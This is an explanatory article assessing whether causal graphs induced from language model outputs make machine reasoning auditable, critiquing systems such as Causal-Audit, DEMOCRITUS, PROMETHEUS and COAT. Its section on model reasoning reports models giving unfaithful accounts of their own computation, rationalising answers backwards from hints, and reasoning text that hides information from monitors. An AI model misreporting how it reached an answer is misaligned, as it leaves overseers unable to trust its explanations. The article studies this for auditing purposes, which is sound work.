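# Can causal graphs built from language model outputs make machine reasoning auditable?

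## Causal graphs, language models and what an audit requires

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from A to B means that changing A directly changes B. Epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists draw these graphs to show what they believe causes what. Some researchers now get them from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask the model for causes and effects, assemble the answers into a graph, and offer it as a record that people can inspect. An induced graph is a causal graph that comes from a language model's outputs, with or without other data.

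The hope is that such a graph makes machine reasoning auditable, meaning that a reviewer can check it in ways that would reveal an error. An induced graph may describe its subject accurately but misrepresent how the model reached its answer, or the reverse.

### A pill, dizziness and falls

Suppose a doctor asks a language model whether a new sleeping pill will make elderly patients fall more often. The model answers yes: the pill causes dizziness, and dizzy people fall. As a graph, that is

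pill → dizziness → falls

Dizziness is a mediator here, a variable through which a cause has its effect. The graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, because following its arrows never leads back to the start. If falls made patients so anxious that they slept worse and took more pills, the graph would need an arrow from falls back to the pill and would no longer be a DAG.

The mechanism is real. *Analysis of fall-related adverse events among older adults* lists dizziness, sedation and poor coordination among the ways in which sedatives can raise the risk of falls. Whether one variable "directly" causes another depends on which variables are in the graph, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains. If the graph omits dizziness, the pill becomes a direct cause of falls. If dizziness is included, a separate arrow from pill to falls would represent any other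 ways the pill causes falls, such as by impairing coordination. The drawing above has no such arrow, which by the usual convention implies that the pill has no other route to falls.

"Changing" a variable also has a technical sense, which is to intervene on it by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the rest of the system alone. In the graph, this means erasing the arrows that point into the variable, and it is written do(pill = yes). A randomised trial aims to do this by letting a coin flip decide who gets the drug. Without the coin flip, the doctor sees only who happens to take sleeping pills, and many of those people sleep badly. If bad sleep itself leads to falls, pill-taking and falling will vary together even if the pill is harmless, because insomnia is a common cause of both.

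In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 care-home residents with insomnia take the pill, as do 100 of 1,000 residents without insomnia. Over a year, 30% of the residents with insomnia and 20% of the others fall, and the pill has no effect on falls. Among the 700 pill-takers, 200 fall (29%), compared with 300 of the other 1,300 residents (23%), so the pill looks dangerous. Yet 25% of residents would fall whether all of them took it or none did. In symbols, P(fall | pill = yes) is about 0.29, while P(fall | do(pill = yes)) is 0.25. If the records contain nothing about sleep, insomnia is a hidden common cause, and nothing in the records shows that it is there.

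Real studies of sleeping pills and falls are similarly messy. In *Insomnia and hypnotic use, recorded in the minimum data set* (2005), which covered 34,163 residents of Michigan nursing homes, insomnia predicted later falls, with an odds ratio of 1.52 (1 would mean no association). Sleeping pills did not clearly predict them (1.13, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.30). Jiang, Xia and colleagues followed 605 people in Shanghai for a year in *Insomnia, Benzodiazepine Use, and Falls among Residents in Long-term Care Facilities* (2019). Insomnia was again associated with more falls, but benzodiazepines, a common class of sedative, were associated with roughly three times the risk of a fall that caused injury. Only 43 of the 605 took benzodiazepines, so that estimate is imprecise.

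A third study, *Medications associated with dizziness or hypotension and adverse outcomes* (Sondh, Bishara and colleagues, 2025), bears on the whole chain. It counted how many medicines with dizziness as a listed side effect each of 15,210 dementia patients in South London was taking. Each additional medicine was associated with a 4% higher risk of emergency hospital admission and no increase in admissions for falls. This doesn't refute the chain, because the records include only falls that ended in hospital and the medicines weren't assigned at random. But it is a reason not to trust a graph just because every link sounds right.

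### What a language model writes about its reasoning

A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time. Its developers train it on large amounts of text instead of writing the rules it follows. During training, the model develops its own strategies, which are spread over billions of computations for every word. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the company, which makes Claude, does not understand how models do most of what they do. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer.

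A model's written explanation of its answer may not describe how it computed that answer. Anthropic examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add but not the one it had used.

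Users may not see the raw text of a model's reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish the reasoning a model generates from the summary a provider may release in its place, and both from the explanation shown in an interface. Each step can lose information. A summary may omit hedges and backtracking, and may make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. A graph built from the summary would carry over these changes.

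### Four things the same arrows may describe

A drawing of nodes and arrows has no necessary relationship to anything causal, as the statistician Dawid points out in *What Is a Causal Graph?* (2024). Somebody has to specify the interpretation from outside the graph. Dawid warns against switching interpretations without noticing, and against mistaking features of the graph for features of what it represents. Such a switch is easy to miss with induced graphs, because they have at least four possible interpretations and the drawing looks the same under all of them.

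The pill graph is a world graph if we read it as a claim about its subject matter. The arrow from dizziness to falls is then a claim about patients. Trials and careful observational studies can provide evidence against it, and its truth doesn't depend on where it came from.

The graph may instead describe the argument in the model's text. The arrow then means only that the answer gives dizziness as a reason for falls. Anyone can check this by reading the answer, but they learn very little from doing so, because a graph can accurately describe a bad argument.

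On a more ambitious reading, the graph describes the model's behaviour over many inputs. A researcher could take a thousand descriptions of drugs and patients, add or remove the mention of dizziness, and record how often the verdict on falls changes. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues build graphs on this principle in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026). In one of their tasks, a model reads a patient's description and chooses between migraine, sinusitis and influenza. The variable "headache" records whether the model detects a headache in the text and which of the three diagnoses it takes the headache to support. The researchers discard the correct diagnoses and keep the model's own, so the graph describes the model rather than medicine. An arrow in such a graph represents a regularity across cases and may not describe any particular answer.

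Finally, the nodes may stand for components inside the network. Anthropic asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, found an internal representation of Texas, and replaced it with the one for California. The output changed from Austin to Sacramento. In the pill example, the equivalent test would be to find whatever represents dizziness inside the network, suppress it, and see whether the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

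A reasoning graph is a graph read as a claim about how the model produced its answer. Graphs of behaviour and graphs of internal components are both reasoning graphs, at different levels of detail. A diagram of the written argument is a reasoning graph only if someone also claims that the argument produced the answer, and that claim needs its own evidence.

The pill graph could easily be true of patients even if the model didn't use it to reach its answer. Suppose the doctor's question had included the remark "I suspect this drug is causing falls". The model might agree, then add dizziness because that is the usual explanation with sleeping pills. A pharmacologist would find nothing wrong with the graph, but the model would have answered no if the doctor had voiced the opposite suspicion.

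The reverse is just as possible. The model might rely on the chain, so that its answer flips whenever someone removes dizziness from it, even though this pill doesn't cause dizziness. The graph would then describe the model accurately but be wrong about the drug. A doctor writing one prescription mainly needs the arrows to be true of the drug. A hospital that plans to let the model answer the next ten thousand such questions also needs to know what the model's answers depend on.

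### Why people want graphs, and why others distrust them

A causal graph separates an argument into individual claims, which makes them easier to dispute one at a time than in a paragraph of fluent prose. A pharmacist can reject the arrow from pill to dizziness without rejecting the one from dizziness to falls. A graph also shows assumptions that prose can leave vague. In *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026) value DAGs because investigators have to specify which variables cause others and which do not. Their example is a finding that people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease. A DAG with arrows from socioeconomic position to both variables shows how they could be associated without bookshelves preventing gum disease. They add that data alone cannot prove the assumptions a DAG displays.

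In *Causal-Audit*, Lan, Yin and colleagues (2026) extend this hope to language models. They object that existing methods leave users with "opaque causal assumptions, unverifiable reasoning paths", and they propose a system that builds an explicit graph for each question, with paths from cause to outcome that a person can inspect. Another attraction is that people could edit the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) describes current practice, in which a doctor might correct one item on a model's diagnostic checklist and expect the diagnosis to change accordingly.

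These are reasonable goals, but the record of how people have used DAGs supports them less than it seems to. Bashir and colleagues recommend that researchers settle their causal assumptions before the analysis, which then depends on those assumptions. When a model prints a graph next to its answer, that does not by itself make the answer depend on the graph.

A causal graph drawn by a language model may be a rationalisation, composed to suit a conclusion the model reached some other way. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists rationalisation as one source of unfaithful reasoning text, along with text that helps the model compute without revealing how and text that carries information in a hidden code. According to the same review, Anthropic and OpenAI publish some evaluations of whether the chain of thought reflects the model's actual reasoning, but no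 leading developer reports a comprehensive set. Anthropic has observed rationalisation in Claude's work on a hard cosine problem. Claude wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it inside the model. When they gave Claude a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. A model can presumably construct a causal graph the same way, and the graph will look more like the result of an analysis than prose does.

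### Five tests for an auditable graph

Visibility is therefore too low a bar, and "auditable" has to break down into things that a graph could fail.

Are the arrows true? This is a question about the world, and for the pill it calls for evidence about patients.

An audit needs to test whether the answer depended on the graph. This is a test of faithfulness, the degree to which a stated account shows what produced the answer. Agreement between the graph and the answer is not enough because, as Somov and colleagues note, a model can write a plausible trace and still take a shortcut from the question to the answer. The test therefore has to be an experiment that alters the reasoning and measures the effect on the answer.

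An audit needs to check whether either graph leaves out anything important. The world graph might omit insomnia, and the reasoning graph might omit the doctor's remark about suspecting the drug. Omissions are harder to catch than errors because a reviewer naturally examines what is in the graph.

A language model may not produce the same causal graph each time it is asked the same question. If a doctor rewords a question and the new graph replaces dizziness with poor coordination and adds insomnia, it is unclear which graph is the record of the model's reasoning. Some variation is acceptable, since the available evidence often fits more than one causal graph. Getting the same graph repeatedly does not prove much either, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

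*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations improve people's decisions to the extent that they let people verify the answer. It gives a maze as a favourable case, because finding the way through takes work but anyone can trace a finished path and see that it crosses no walls. Without trusting the model, a reviewer can't tell whether an arrow from pill to dizziness is true just by looking at it, but can use it to work out which trial data to find.

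*Causal-Audit* shows how easily this test can be overlooked. In its auditing stage, a language model estimates, for each arrow, whether removing or reversing the cause would change the effect. This may well filter out some bad arrows, but it is still a model's assessment of a model's output. Audit standards elsewhere call for more independence. *TEAS* (2026), a proposed standard for educational AI, requires that inspection be possible through independent third parties, not solely through the vendor's interfaces or self-reported figures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), on the safety practices of AI companies, recommends that auditors be free of commercial influence and able to define their own measures instead of validating the company's.

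A reviewer needs to be competent as well as independent. Li and colleagues had language models analyse computer code for security flaws. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect, with access to the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For one of the models under review, the jury matched the human grades 42% of the time, when grading everything "correct" would have matched 53%. Across all three models under review, it marked as incorrect only 4 of the 34 analyses that humans had judged incorrect. One of those it passed blamed a memory overflow on null characters embedded in the text, which is impossible because the functions in question all stop at the same null character. Two humans with the same materials rejected that analysis, and they agreed with each other moderately well over the whole set. Stronger juries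 may do better, but whether reasoning can be checked depends partly on the reviewer. A graph that a pharmacologist could audit in ten minutes may be too difficult for the patient or another model to check.

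## How systems turn model answers into a causal graph

To turn a language model's sentences into a causal graph, a system has to decide which phrases count as variables, which sentences count as arrows, and which arrows to discard. The last decision matters most for an audit, because if nothing could have removed an arrow, its presence shows only that the model wrote it. In some existing systems, the model that proposed an arrow also checks it. Others use a statistical test, and some don't check the arrows at all.

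### A model that checks its own arrows

Lan and colleagues built Causal-Audit for two-answer questions about whether a change in X makes Y more or less likely, such as "If care-home residents start on this sleeping pill, will fewer of them fall?" The model gets no background text and has to supply the mechanism itself.

The model first copies the cause, the outcome, the direction word ("fewer") and any negation from the question. The system then works with two neutral variables, the pill and falls, and translates the result back into the question's wording.

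The system grows a graph outward from the pill by breadth-first search, finding all the one-step effects before any two-step effects. The model proposes up to three direct effects of the pill, perhaps dizziness, deeper sleep and a dry mouth, and labels each arrow "increases" or "decreases". The prompt names falls as the target and includes instructions to propose steps towards it and not to repeat variables the search has already visited. After each round, the model ranks the new variables by how promising they look as a route to falls, and the system keeps the top two, probably dropping dry mouth in this example. The search runs for at most four rounds. If it stops just short of falls, for example at "loss of balance", the model judges whether a direct link is plausible, and if so, the system adds a "bridge" arrow.

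The search only moves forwards from the pill, so insomnia can't enter the graph as a reason for taking it. That is defensible for a question about an intervention, which removes the arrows into the pill anyway. But a reviewer will see only the routes by which the pill might cause falls, and not the rival explanation that pill-takers fall because of their insomnia.

Then comes the audit. The system lists the paths from the pill to falls and drops any path that contradicts the premise, such as one that runs through "the resident stops taking the pill". The model then gives each arrow on the remaining paths a score between 0 and 1 for whether changing the cause would change the effect. The score of the whole path is a product:

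S(path) = P × V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₖ

Here P is 1 if the path is consistent with the premise and 0 if it isn't, and the Vs are the scores of its k arrows. The system discards any path that scores below 0.6. A path with three arrows scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 gets 0.648, so the system keeps it. A path with four arrows scored 0.88 each gets 0.5997, so the system discards it, even though its weakest arrow scores higher than the 0.8 arrow in the first path.

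Being stricter with long chains makes sense because each added link could be wrong. The product would equal the probability that all the arrows hold if the scores were accurate probabilities and the errors were independent. Neither assumption is safe when the same model proposes and scores every arrow. If the model is wrong about what the drug does, that error will raise several scores at once. The published prompt for this check also doesn't match the formula, because it allows only true or false as an answer. Taken literally, it would give every path a score of 1 or 0, so any threshold between those values would give the same result.

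To reach an answer, the system counts "increases" as +1 and "decreases" as −1 and multiplies along each path. The path from pill to dizziness to falls gives (+1)(+1) = +1, meaning more falls. Another path might run through deeper sleep, which reduces night-time wandering, which would otherwise lead to falls: (+1)(−1)(+1) = −1, meaning fewer. Each path carries a weight equal to its audit score, minus a discount for any bridge arrows. If W⁺ and W⁻ are the total weights on the two sides and n is the number of paths, the confidence in the graph's verdict is (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero)

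C = |W⁺ − W⁻| / (W⁺ + W⁻) × log(1 + n)

Suppose the dizziness path scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the sleep path scores 0.648. With natural logarithms, C is 0.162/1.458 × 1.10, or about 0.12. With a single unopposed path, C would be 0.69.

These weights reflect how believable each path is, not how large its effect is. If the pill made a few residents slightly dizzy but kept most of them safely in bed, the dizziness path would still have the higher weight, 0.81 to 0.648. The multiplier log(1 + n) is also odd because it raises confidence as the number of paths grows, even if those paths share a doubtful arrow.

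When C is low, the system shows the surviving paths to the model and asks for its own answer. If that answer disagrees with the graph, the system uses the model's answer. A reader could then receive a graph that implies more falls alongside the answer "fewer". When C is high, a program calculates the answer from the paths, so the answer depends on the graph, as it does in systems that execute the whole graph as code. Lan and colleagues report one accuracy figure for both routes combined, which doesn't show how often the graph determines the answer.

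### What Causal-Audit's accuracy figures measure

Lan and colleagues tested the system on three sets of questions, using three small models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the accuracy of the models' direct answers, followed by their accuracy with Causal-Audit.

| Question set | Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus (medical) | 200 | 66.0% → 67.0% | 43.5% → 74.5% | 42.5% → 81.5% |
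| WIQA (science processes) | 212 | 56.1% → 67.9% | 31.1% → 65.1% | 44.3% → 60.4% |
| CauseNet (general) | 100 | 68.0% → 79.0% | 72.0% → 87.0% | 66.0% → 79.0% |

Causal-Audit also beat chain of thought and two more elaborate prompting methods in all nine comparisons, and on WIQA it beat CDCR-SFT, which trains a model to draw a graph before answering. Its lead over the best prompting method, including direct answering, ranged from 1 to 28.5 points. One point on the medical set equals two questions. With 100 questions, a score of 79% has a margin of error of about 8 points.

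Mistral-7B's baseline score on WIQA was 31%, although random guessing gets 50% on two-choice questions. Reversing all of its answers would have scored 69%, better than the 65% it reached with Causal-Audit. A model that scores this far below chance has probably misread the questions in some systematic way. Nearly half of the medical questions contain a negation, and the first stage of Causal-Audit separates out negations and direction words. Some of the improvement in the table may therefore come from reading the questions more accurately rather than from the causal graph.

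The scoring was generous as well. Lan and colleagues report accuracy "under a best-of-multiple-attempts setting" but don't define it further. If this means counting the best attempt at each question, two coin tosses per question would score 75%. Llama's 67.9% on WIQA is the highest result from a search over twelve settings, apparently on the same 212 questions. The lowest result was 62.3%.

A more basic problem is how the tests define a correct answer. For the medical questions, Lan and colleagues compared how common a disease is among patients with and without some feature, and set the correct answer to "more" if the disease was more common with it. They fairly describe these labels as proxies based on association, but the questions ask about interventions. In the invented care-home example, pill-takers fell more often than the others although the pill had no effect. This method would label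 the pill as a cause of more falls unless the gap was small enough to discard as a close case. A system that correctly attributed the difference to insomnia could not give that result, because the tests leave out "no effect" as a correct answer.

The CauseNet questions are circular in a different way. Each label is the product of the signs along a chain of causal claims gathered from the web, with missing signs treated as positive. Causal-Audit also multiplies signs to get its answers, so high accuracy here shows that it can reconstruct the sign of such a chain, which is easier than correctly identifying real causal effects.

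One worked case in the paper shows how far a correct answer can be from a correct graph. The question concerns a patient who has *not* noticed any new fatigue or muscle aches, and asks whether this makes Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, more or less likely. With ordinary chain of thought the model answered "more", because early Chagas disease can have no symptoms. Causal-Audit gave the reference answer, "less", with a confidence of 0.85. Three paths survived its audit:

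- no new symptoms → *worse* overall health; better overall health → *more* Chagas
- no new symptoms → *more* risk factors → *more* Chagas
- no new symptoms → *more* risk factors → *higher* infection probability → *less* Chagas

The first and third paths each have two reversed signs, which cancel when multiplied. The second path has only one obvious error, so it gives the wrong answer, but the other two outvote it. The model had scored the retained arrows at about 0.9 to 1.0.

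This example partly supports the case for graphs, because people don't need medical training to see that a higher probability of infection can't make the infection less likely. But the audit stage missed the mistake that the reader found, and the accuracy score wouldn't have revealed it either, since the answer was correct.

### Collecting causal statements by the thousand

Causal-Audit builds a small graph for one question. *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (Mahadevan, 2025) describes DEMOCRITUS, a system that tries to map whole fields such as economics and biology. DEMOCRITUS starts from a list of broad topics and has a model, usually the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next, list ten subtopics of each, then subtopics of those, for up to five levels. For every topic, the model writes causal questions ("What causes a rise in the price of gold?") and short statements of the form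 "X causes Y" or "X leads to Y".

A parser then cuts each sentence into a triple of subject, relation and object. One of the triples about gold is

(decline in the value of the U.S. dollar, leads to, higher gold prices)

The subjects and objects become the nodes of a graph, and the relations become its arrows. Finally, a neural network that Mahadevan calls a Geometric Transformer gives each node a position based on the meaning of its wording and adjusted for its neighbours, and another program flattens the result into a map people can view. Clusters on this map show which variables have similar wording and connections, but they aren't evidence that any of the arrows are true.

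No stage of this pipeline can reject an arrow because it is false. The prompts require three causal statements about a topic, so the model will write three even if it has no basis for them. For the topic of game theory, one resulting arrow runs from "the presence of nash equilibrium" to "how rational agents make decisions over time". A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone, and it is hard to say what it would mean to set this variable by hand. Mahadevan lists the arrow among examples of "real causal effects", but acknowledges right afterwards that nobody has validated the proposed relationships against data or experiments.

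One run used 90,016 statements and yielded 54,514 concepts and 57,390 relations. At a minute per relation, a reviewer working forty hours a week would need almost six months to read all the relations once. Building a graph is much faster. A run on economics with 7,004 topics took about 16 hours on a desktop computer, nearly all of it spent on calls to the language model.

The graphs are also far less connected than the maps make them look. The biology graph has 36,720 variables and 21,621 arrows. Each arrow can join at most two pieces into one, so there must be at least 36,720 − 21,621 = 15,099 separate pieces, averaging at most about 2.4 variables each. The largest has 153 variables, and 97 of its arrows touch a single variable. Mahadevan interprets the pieces as subfields such as genetics and botany, but there are more than twice as many pieces as topics. A likelier explanation is that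 DEMOCRITUS creates a new node for every distinct wording. In the gold example, "price of gold rises", "higher gold prices" and "gold accumulation and prices" are different nodes. If one sentence says that sleeping pills cause dizziness and the next says that feeling dizzy causes falls, the graph has no chain from pills to falls to inspect.

Mahadevan hopes that errors will end up on the fringes of the graph while well-supported mechanisms become hubs. This could happen with random errors, but a popular misconception would turn up under many topics and become a hub itself. He proposes to add deliberately false statements, such as "exercising less improves cardiorespiratory fitness", and see where they end up in the graph. He also plans to repeat the pipeline with different random seeds and to compare models from 8 to 235 billion parameters. Earlier in the paper, he describes the graphs as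 robust to noise and repeated runs, but he reports no results from these experiments. The proposed comparison of repeated runs would also look only at variables that appear in every run, so it would miss the most obvious kind of instability, which is variables appearing in some runs but not others.

Mahadevan calls the graphs "hypothesis spaces" and "narrative maps" and does not claim that their arrows are true causal effects or that the method has dealt with confounding. He says the graphs carry no guarantee of identifiability, meaning that the evidence and assumptions fit only one graph. He also warns that the Geometric Transformer may arrange false claims neatly, "giving them an appearance of coherence". A DEMOCRITUS graph is therefore an unchecked world graph. It is not a reasoning graph, because there is no particular answer whose origin it could explain.

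### Giving every arrow a source

*PROMETHEUS* (Mahadevan, 2026), the main successor to DEMOCRITUS, keeps most of the extraction steps but draws its claims from documents. A language model extracts causal claims from retrieved papers and attaches each claim to the passage it came from. A reviewer can then open the passage and check whether the paper supports the claim, though this doesn't establish that the paper is right.

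PROMETHEUS also builds small models instead of a single graph. It sorts claims into local contexts, such as a species or a method of measurement, and gives each context its own model. Where two models overlap, it compares their scores for the same causal claims and records any disagreement instead of averaging the scores. This is sensible for the ocean-warming literature, since heat may harm the larvae of one species but not another.

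In a demonstration on rising ocean temperatures and fish, the system retrieved 11 studies and extracted 3,065 events, which it divided among 199 contexts, for about $1.24 in model fees. It classed 194 of 198 overlaps as compatible. This is limited evidence of agreement between studies, because every comparison was between a local model and the model of the whole collection, which includes the same claims. Several contexts that agree may well come from the same paper, since all 199 were drawn from 11 papers. The best-supported finding, that food shortage makes purple sea urchin larvae less tolerant of heat, rests on 45 extracted claims. This is a count of sentences, so it gives little indication of how many independent studies support the finding.

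Differences in wording also still cause problems. PROMETHEUS flagged a conflict over whether poor larval survival "affects" or "reduces" kelp-forest productivity, though the two descriptions are compatible. In a second demonstration, on GLP-1 weight-loss drugs, it gave different statuses to two links that look like the same claim. It marked the link from "GLP-1RA signaling" to "paralytic ileus risk" (a risk that the bowel stops moving) as unresolved, but the link from "increased GLP-1 receptor agonist signaling" to "risk of paralytic ileus" as agreed.

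Some demonstrations also use the data or code published with a paper. One uses single-cell measurements from a well-known protein-signalling experiment and replaces one experimental condition with another to see what changes. These data can show that a claim is wrong, which more text from the model could not do. For graphs built from text alone, Mahadevan says that an intervention query tests the language-derived model and does not automatically identify a causal effect. Consistency between repeated runs is now part of a proposed evaluation programme.

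*Odyssey* (Mahadevan, 2026) makes PROMETHEUS one of five components in a larger system. Another component, named after the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, writes out the grounds for each claim, the reasoning that connects those grounds to the claim, and the conditions under which the claim would fail. A reviewer might find this record easier to dispute than an arrow with no explanation. Mahadevan states that PROMETHEUS does not treat a language model as an oracle for causal discovery.

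### Statistics on the model's own writing

Causal discovery algorithms normally infer a graph from measurements. *Causality Elicitation from Large Language Models* (Kameyama, Kato et al., 2026) applies them to documents that a language model wrote. In the sleeping pill example, the model would write 100 short documents about sleeping pills in care homes and then list the events in each one. A clustering program would group similar phrases, so that "residents feel dizzy" and "dizziness increases" become one event. The result would be a table with a row for each document and a column for each event, with a 1 where the document mentions the event and a 0 where it doesn't.

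Three standard algorithms then infer causal graphs from this table. One of them, PC, starts with a link between every pair of events and deletes a link if the two events are unrelated after it accounts for certain other events. It then determines the direction of some of the remaining links.

This is a proper statistical check and can remove arrows, but it checks only the documents. If documents that mention dizziness also tend to mention falls, the algorithm will link the two, and the link describes a habit in the model's writing. Some links may simply reflect a document's tone. If documents written in a cautious tone list every side effect and those in a cheerful tone list none, dizziness and dry mouth will appear together even if they are unrelated, because tone is a hidden common cause of both mentions.

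The table also leaves out the most useful causal information in the text, the direction of cause and effect. "Dizziness causes falls" and "falls cause dizziness" produce the same row of ones and zeros. Kameyama and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows mainly reflect which events appear together, because the table doesn't record order. The approach has one advantage over asking for causal statements directly: it can pick up associations that the model's answers never make explicit.

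Their two case studies concern the effect of Donald Trump's policies on the Japanese economy and the effect of American investment in AI on the price of gold. Each uses 100 generated documents, with 30 events in the first and 20 in the second. Thirty events make 435 pairs, which is a lot to assess from 100 documents. In the gold study, the PC graph has one path through financial conditions and another through geopolitics and technological rivalry, and the two meet at demand for gold. The graph reads like a sensible summary of what commentators say about gold.

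The Japanese list shows how hard it is to extract clean variables from prose. "Monitor U.S. policy changes and economic actions through 2028" is an instruction to the reader rather than a variable. "U.S. tariffs threaten Japan's auto industry and export margins" combines a cause and its effect in one variable, so the graph can't show an arrow between them. Two entries both describe tighter export controls on China.

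Kameyama and colleagues offer the graphs to experts as hypotheses to refute or refine, and don't claim that they are true of the world. They say the graphs still need to be checked with repeated runs, expert review and outside datasets. Such a graph could help someone study the model, for instance by showing which events it tends to mention together when writing about tariffs. The graph would describe the model's behaviour over many documents but could not explain any particular answer.

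### Letting outside data decide

In COAT, an earlier system from *Discovery of the Hidden World with Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the language model proposes the variables but doesn't judge the arrows between them. A statistical algorithm finds the structure, and Liu and colleagues say that language models "are not involved in the causal discovery process".

Suppose a care home has thousands of nurses' notes and a record of who fell. Causal discovery needs columns of data, but the notes are text. COAT would show a model a sample of notes from residents who fell and residents who didn't, and ask which factors might distinguish the two groups. The model might propose "signs of dizziness", with rules for coding a note as 1, 0 or −1. Another model would apply those rules to every note. The FCI algorithm, which allows for hidden common causes, would then search the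 resulting table for causal structure.

COAT then groups the cases by the factors found so far and picks the group whose outcomes remain hardest to predict. It shows these cases to the model and prompts it for other factors that might matter. If dizziness doesn't account for some residents' falls, their notes may lead the model to propose insomnia. The loop repeats until new factors stop helping or it reaches the maximum number of rounds. The goal is a Markov blanket, a set of factors that contains all the information in the text about the outcome.

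The main test used 200 apple reviews with ratings. Five factors belonged in the rating's Markov blanket, and a sixth was related to the rating but did not belong. When GPT-4 saw only a description of the task, it found an average of 2.7 of the five and added 2.3 irrelevant ones. With COAT it found 4.0 and added none. Much of the improvement came from seeing the reviews. In a single round with chain of thought, GPT-4 found 4.3 factors, and its overall score, which also penalises wrong factors, was 0.84, compared with 0.85 for COAT. The full loop helped Mistral-Medium more, which scored 0.96 with it and 0.79 with a single round. Models asked directly for the causal direction between each pair of factors produced many false arrows, though these models date from 2023 and 2024.

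GPT-4 wrote the apple reviews from attributes and preferences that the researchers gave it. This is a reasonable test because the true graph is known, but the data are not independent of language models. GPT-4 also wrote the clinical notes in a second test, on shoulder pain. The clearest use of outside data is a study of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, in which COAT used climate records. It identified 13 factors, and several of the paths it found, such as those involving sea-level pressure and cloud cover, match the existing literature. Liu and colleagues present another path, which starts from soil temperature on the South American coast, as a hypothesis because the true causal graph of the climate is unknown.

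Outside data can contradict an arrow, but only if the system measures the variables properly. COAT assumes that the coding step preserves every pattern of independence among the factors. Suppose that the pill causes falls only through dizziness, and the model codes half of the dizzy residents as not dizzy. Among residents coded as not dizzy, pill-takers would still fall more often, because more of them are dizzy. The algorithm could then add a false direct arrow from the pill to falls. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 coded the apple reviews accurately, but nurses' notes are likely to be harder. The system also can't test a factor that no model proposes, and the feedback loop can help find a missing factor only if the text contains some trace of it.

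Later systems still use data to correct a model's suggestions. In *DMCD* (2026), a model drafts a whole graph from descriptions of the variables, and statistical tests on observed data then prompt revisions to particular arrows. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) instead uses a single model call to identify which arrow directions to require and which to forbid.

The data don't always determine which way an arrow points. In the apple test, COAT failed to recover the arrow between taste and juiciness, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the limits of FCI. The algorithm relies on patterns of independence, and graphs with arrows in opposite directions can imply the same patterns. Other algorithms can determine more directions, but they need stronger assumptions. LiNGAM, for example, assumes that every relationship is linear and that the random variation does not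 follow a bell curve.

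## When the evidence fits only one causal graph

Even a thousand more apple reviews might not have let COAT determine the direction of the arrow between taste and juiciness, because graphs with the arrow in either direction may fit any set of reviews equally well. A graph is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence and assumptions. Identifiability determines which arrows someone auditing a world graph could ever check against data. For the rest, the auditor has to trust whoever supplied them.

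### Three graphs, one table

In this example, three yes-or-no variables, A, B and C, are each "yes" half the time. B matches A in 90% of cases, C matches B in 90% of cases, and the two kinds of mismatch are independent. In a typical 1,000 cases, all three agree in 810, A is the odd one out in 90, C in another 90, and B in 10. A and C therefore match in 820 cases, or 82%.

B accounts for the whole association between A and C. Among the 500 cases where B is yes, C is yes in 405 of the 450 where A is yes and in 45 of the 50 where A is no, which is 90% both times. Once we know B, learning A doesn't help us predict C, so A and C are independent given B.

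A → B → C would produce these figures if a coin toss set A, B copied A with one error in ten, and C copied B with the same error rate. So would tossing the coin for C and copying backwards (A ← B ← C), or tossing it for B and copying outwards in both directions (A ← B → C). If A is the sleeping pill, B is dizziness and C is falls, the first graph means that the pill makes people dizzy and dizzy people fall. The second means that falls leave people dizzy and doctors give dizzy people the pill. The third means that dizziness leads both to the pill and to falls. The table fits all three explanations equally well, even though it matters a great deal to the residents which one is true.

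The general reason is a line of algebra from Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*:

P(a) × P(b | a) = P(a, b) = P(b) × P(a | b)

The numbers needed to describe the data with one graph are enough to calculate the numbers for the other, so neither can fit better.

In A → B ← C, by contrast, A and C are separate coin tosses that both influence B, so they would match 50% of the time instead of 82%. They would also become associated once B is known, the opposite of what the table shows. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, explain this with a car that won't start. A dead battery and an empty tank are unrelated, but if the car won't start, learning that the battery is fine makes an empty tank more likely.

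A collider is a variable where two arrows meet head to head. Verma and Pearl proved that two DAGs imply the same independences exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders between unlinked variables. Such DAGs belong to the same Markov equivalence class.

Three variables allow 25 DAGs, which fall into 11 classes. Only four of the 25 are alone in their class: the graph with no arrows and the three graphs that consist of a single collider. Four variables allow 543 DAGs in 185 classes. Gillispie and Perlman (2013), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, counted classes by computer for up to ten variables. With ten variables, the average class has about 3.7 members, but some classes are far larger. If all ten variables are linked to one another, the class has 10! = 3,628,800 members, and independences in the data cannot orient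 any of the arrows, however large the sample.

*Interpretable confidence regions for causal discovery* (2026) describes the usual way to draw a class, which is to use an arrow where an edge has the same direction in every member and a plain line where it doesn't. The example becomes A — B — C, with no arrowheads, because the table doesn't determine the direction of either edge.

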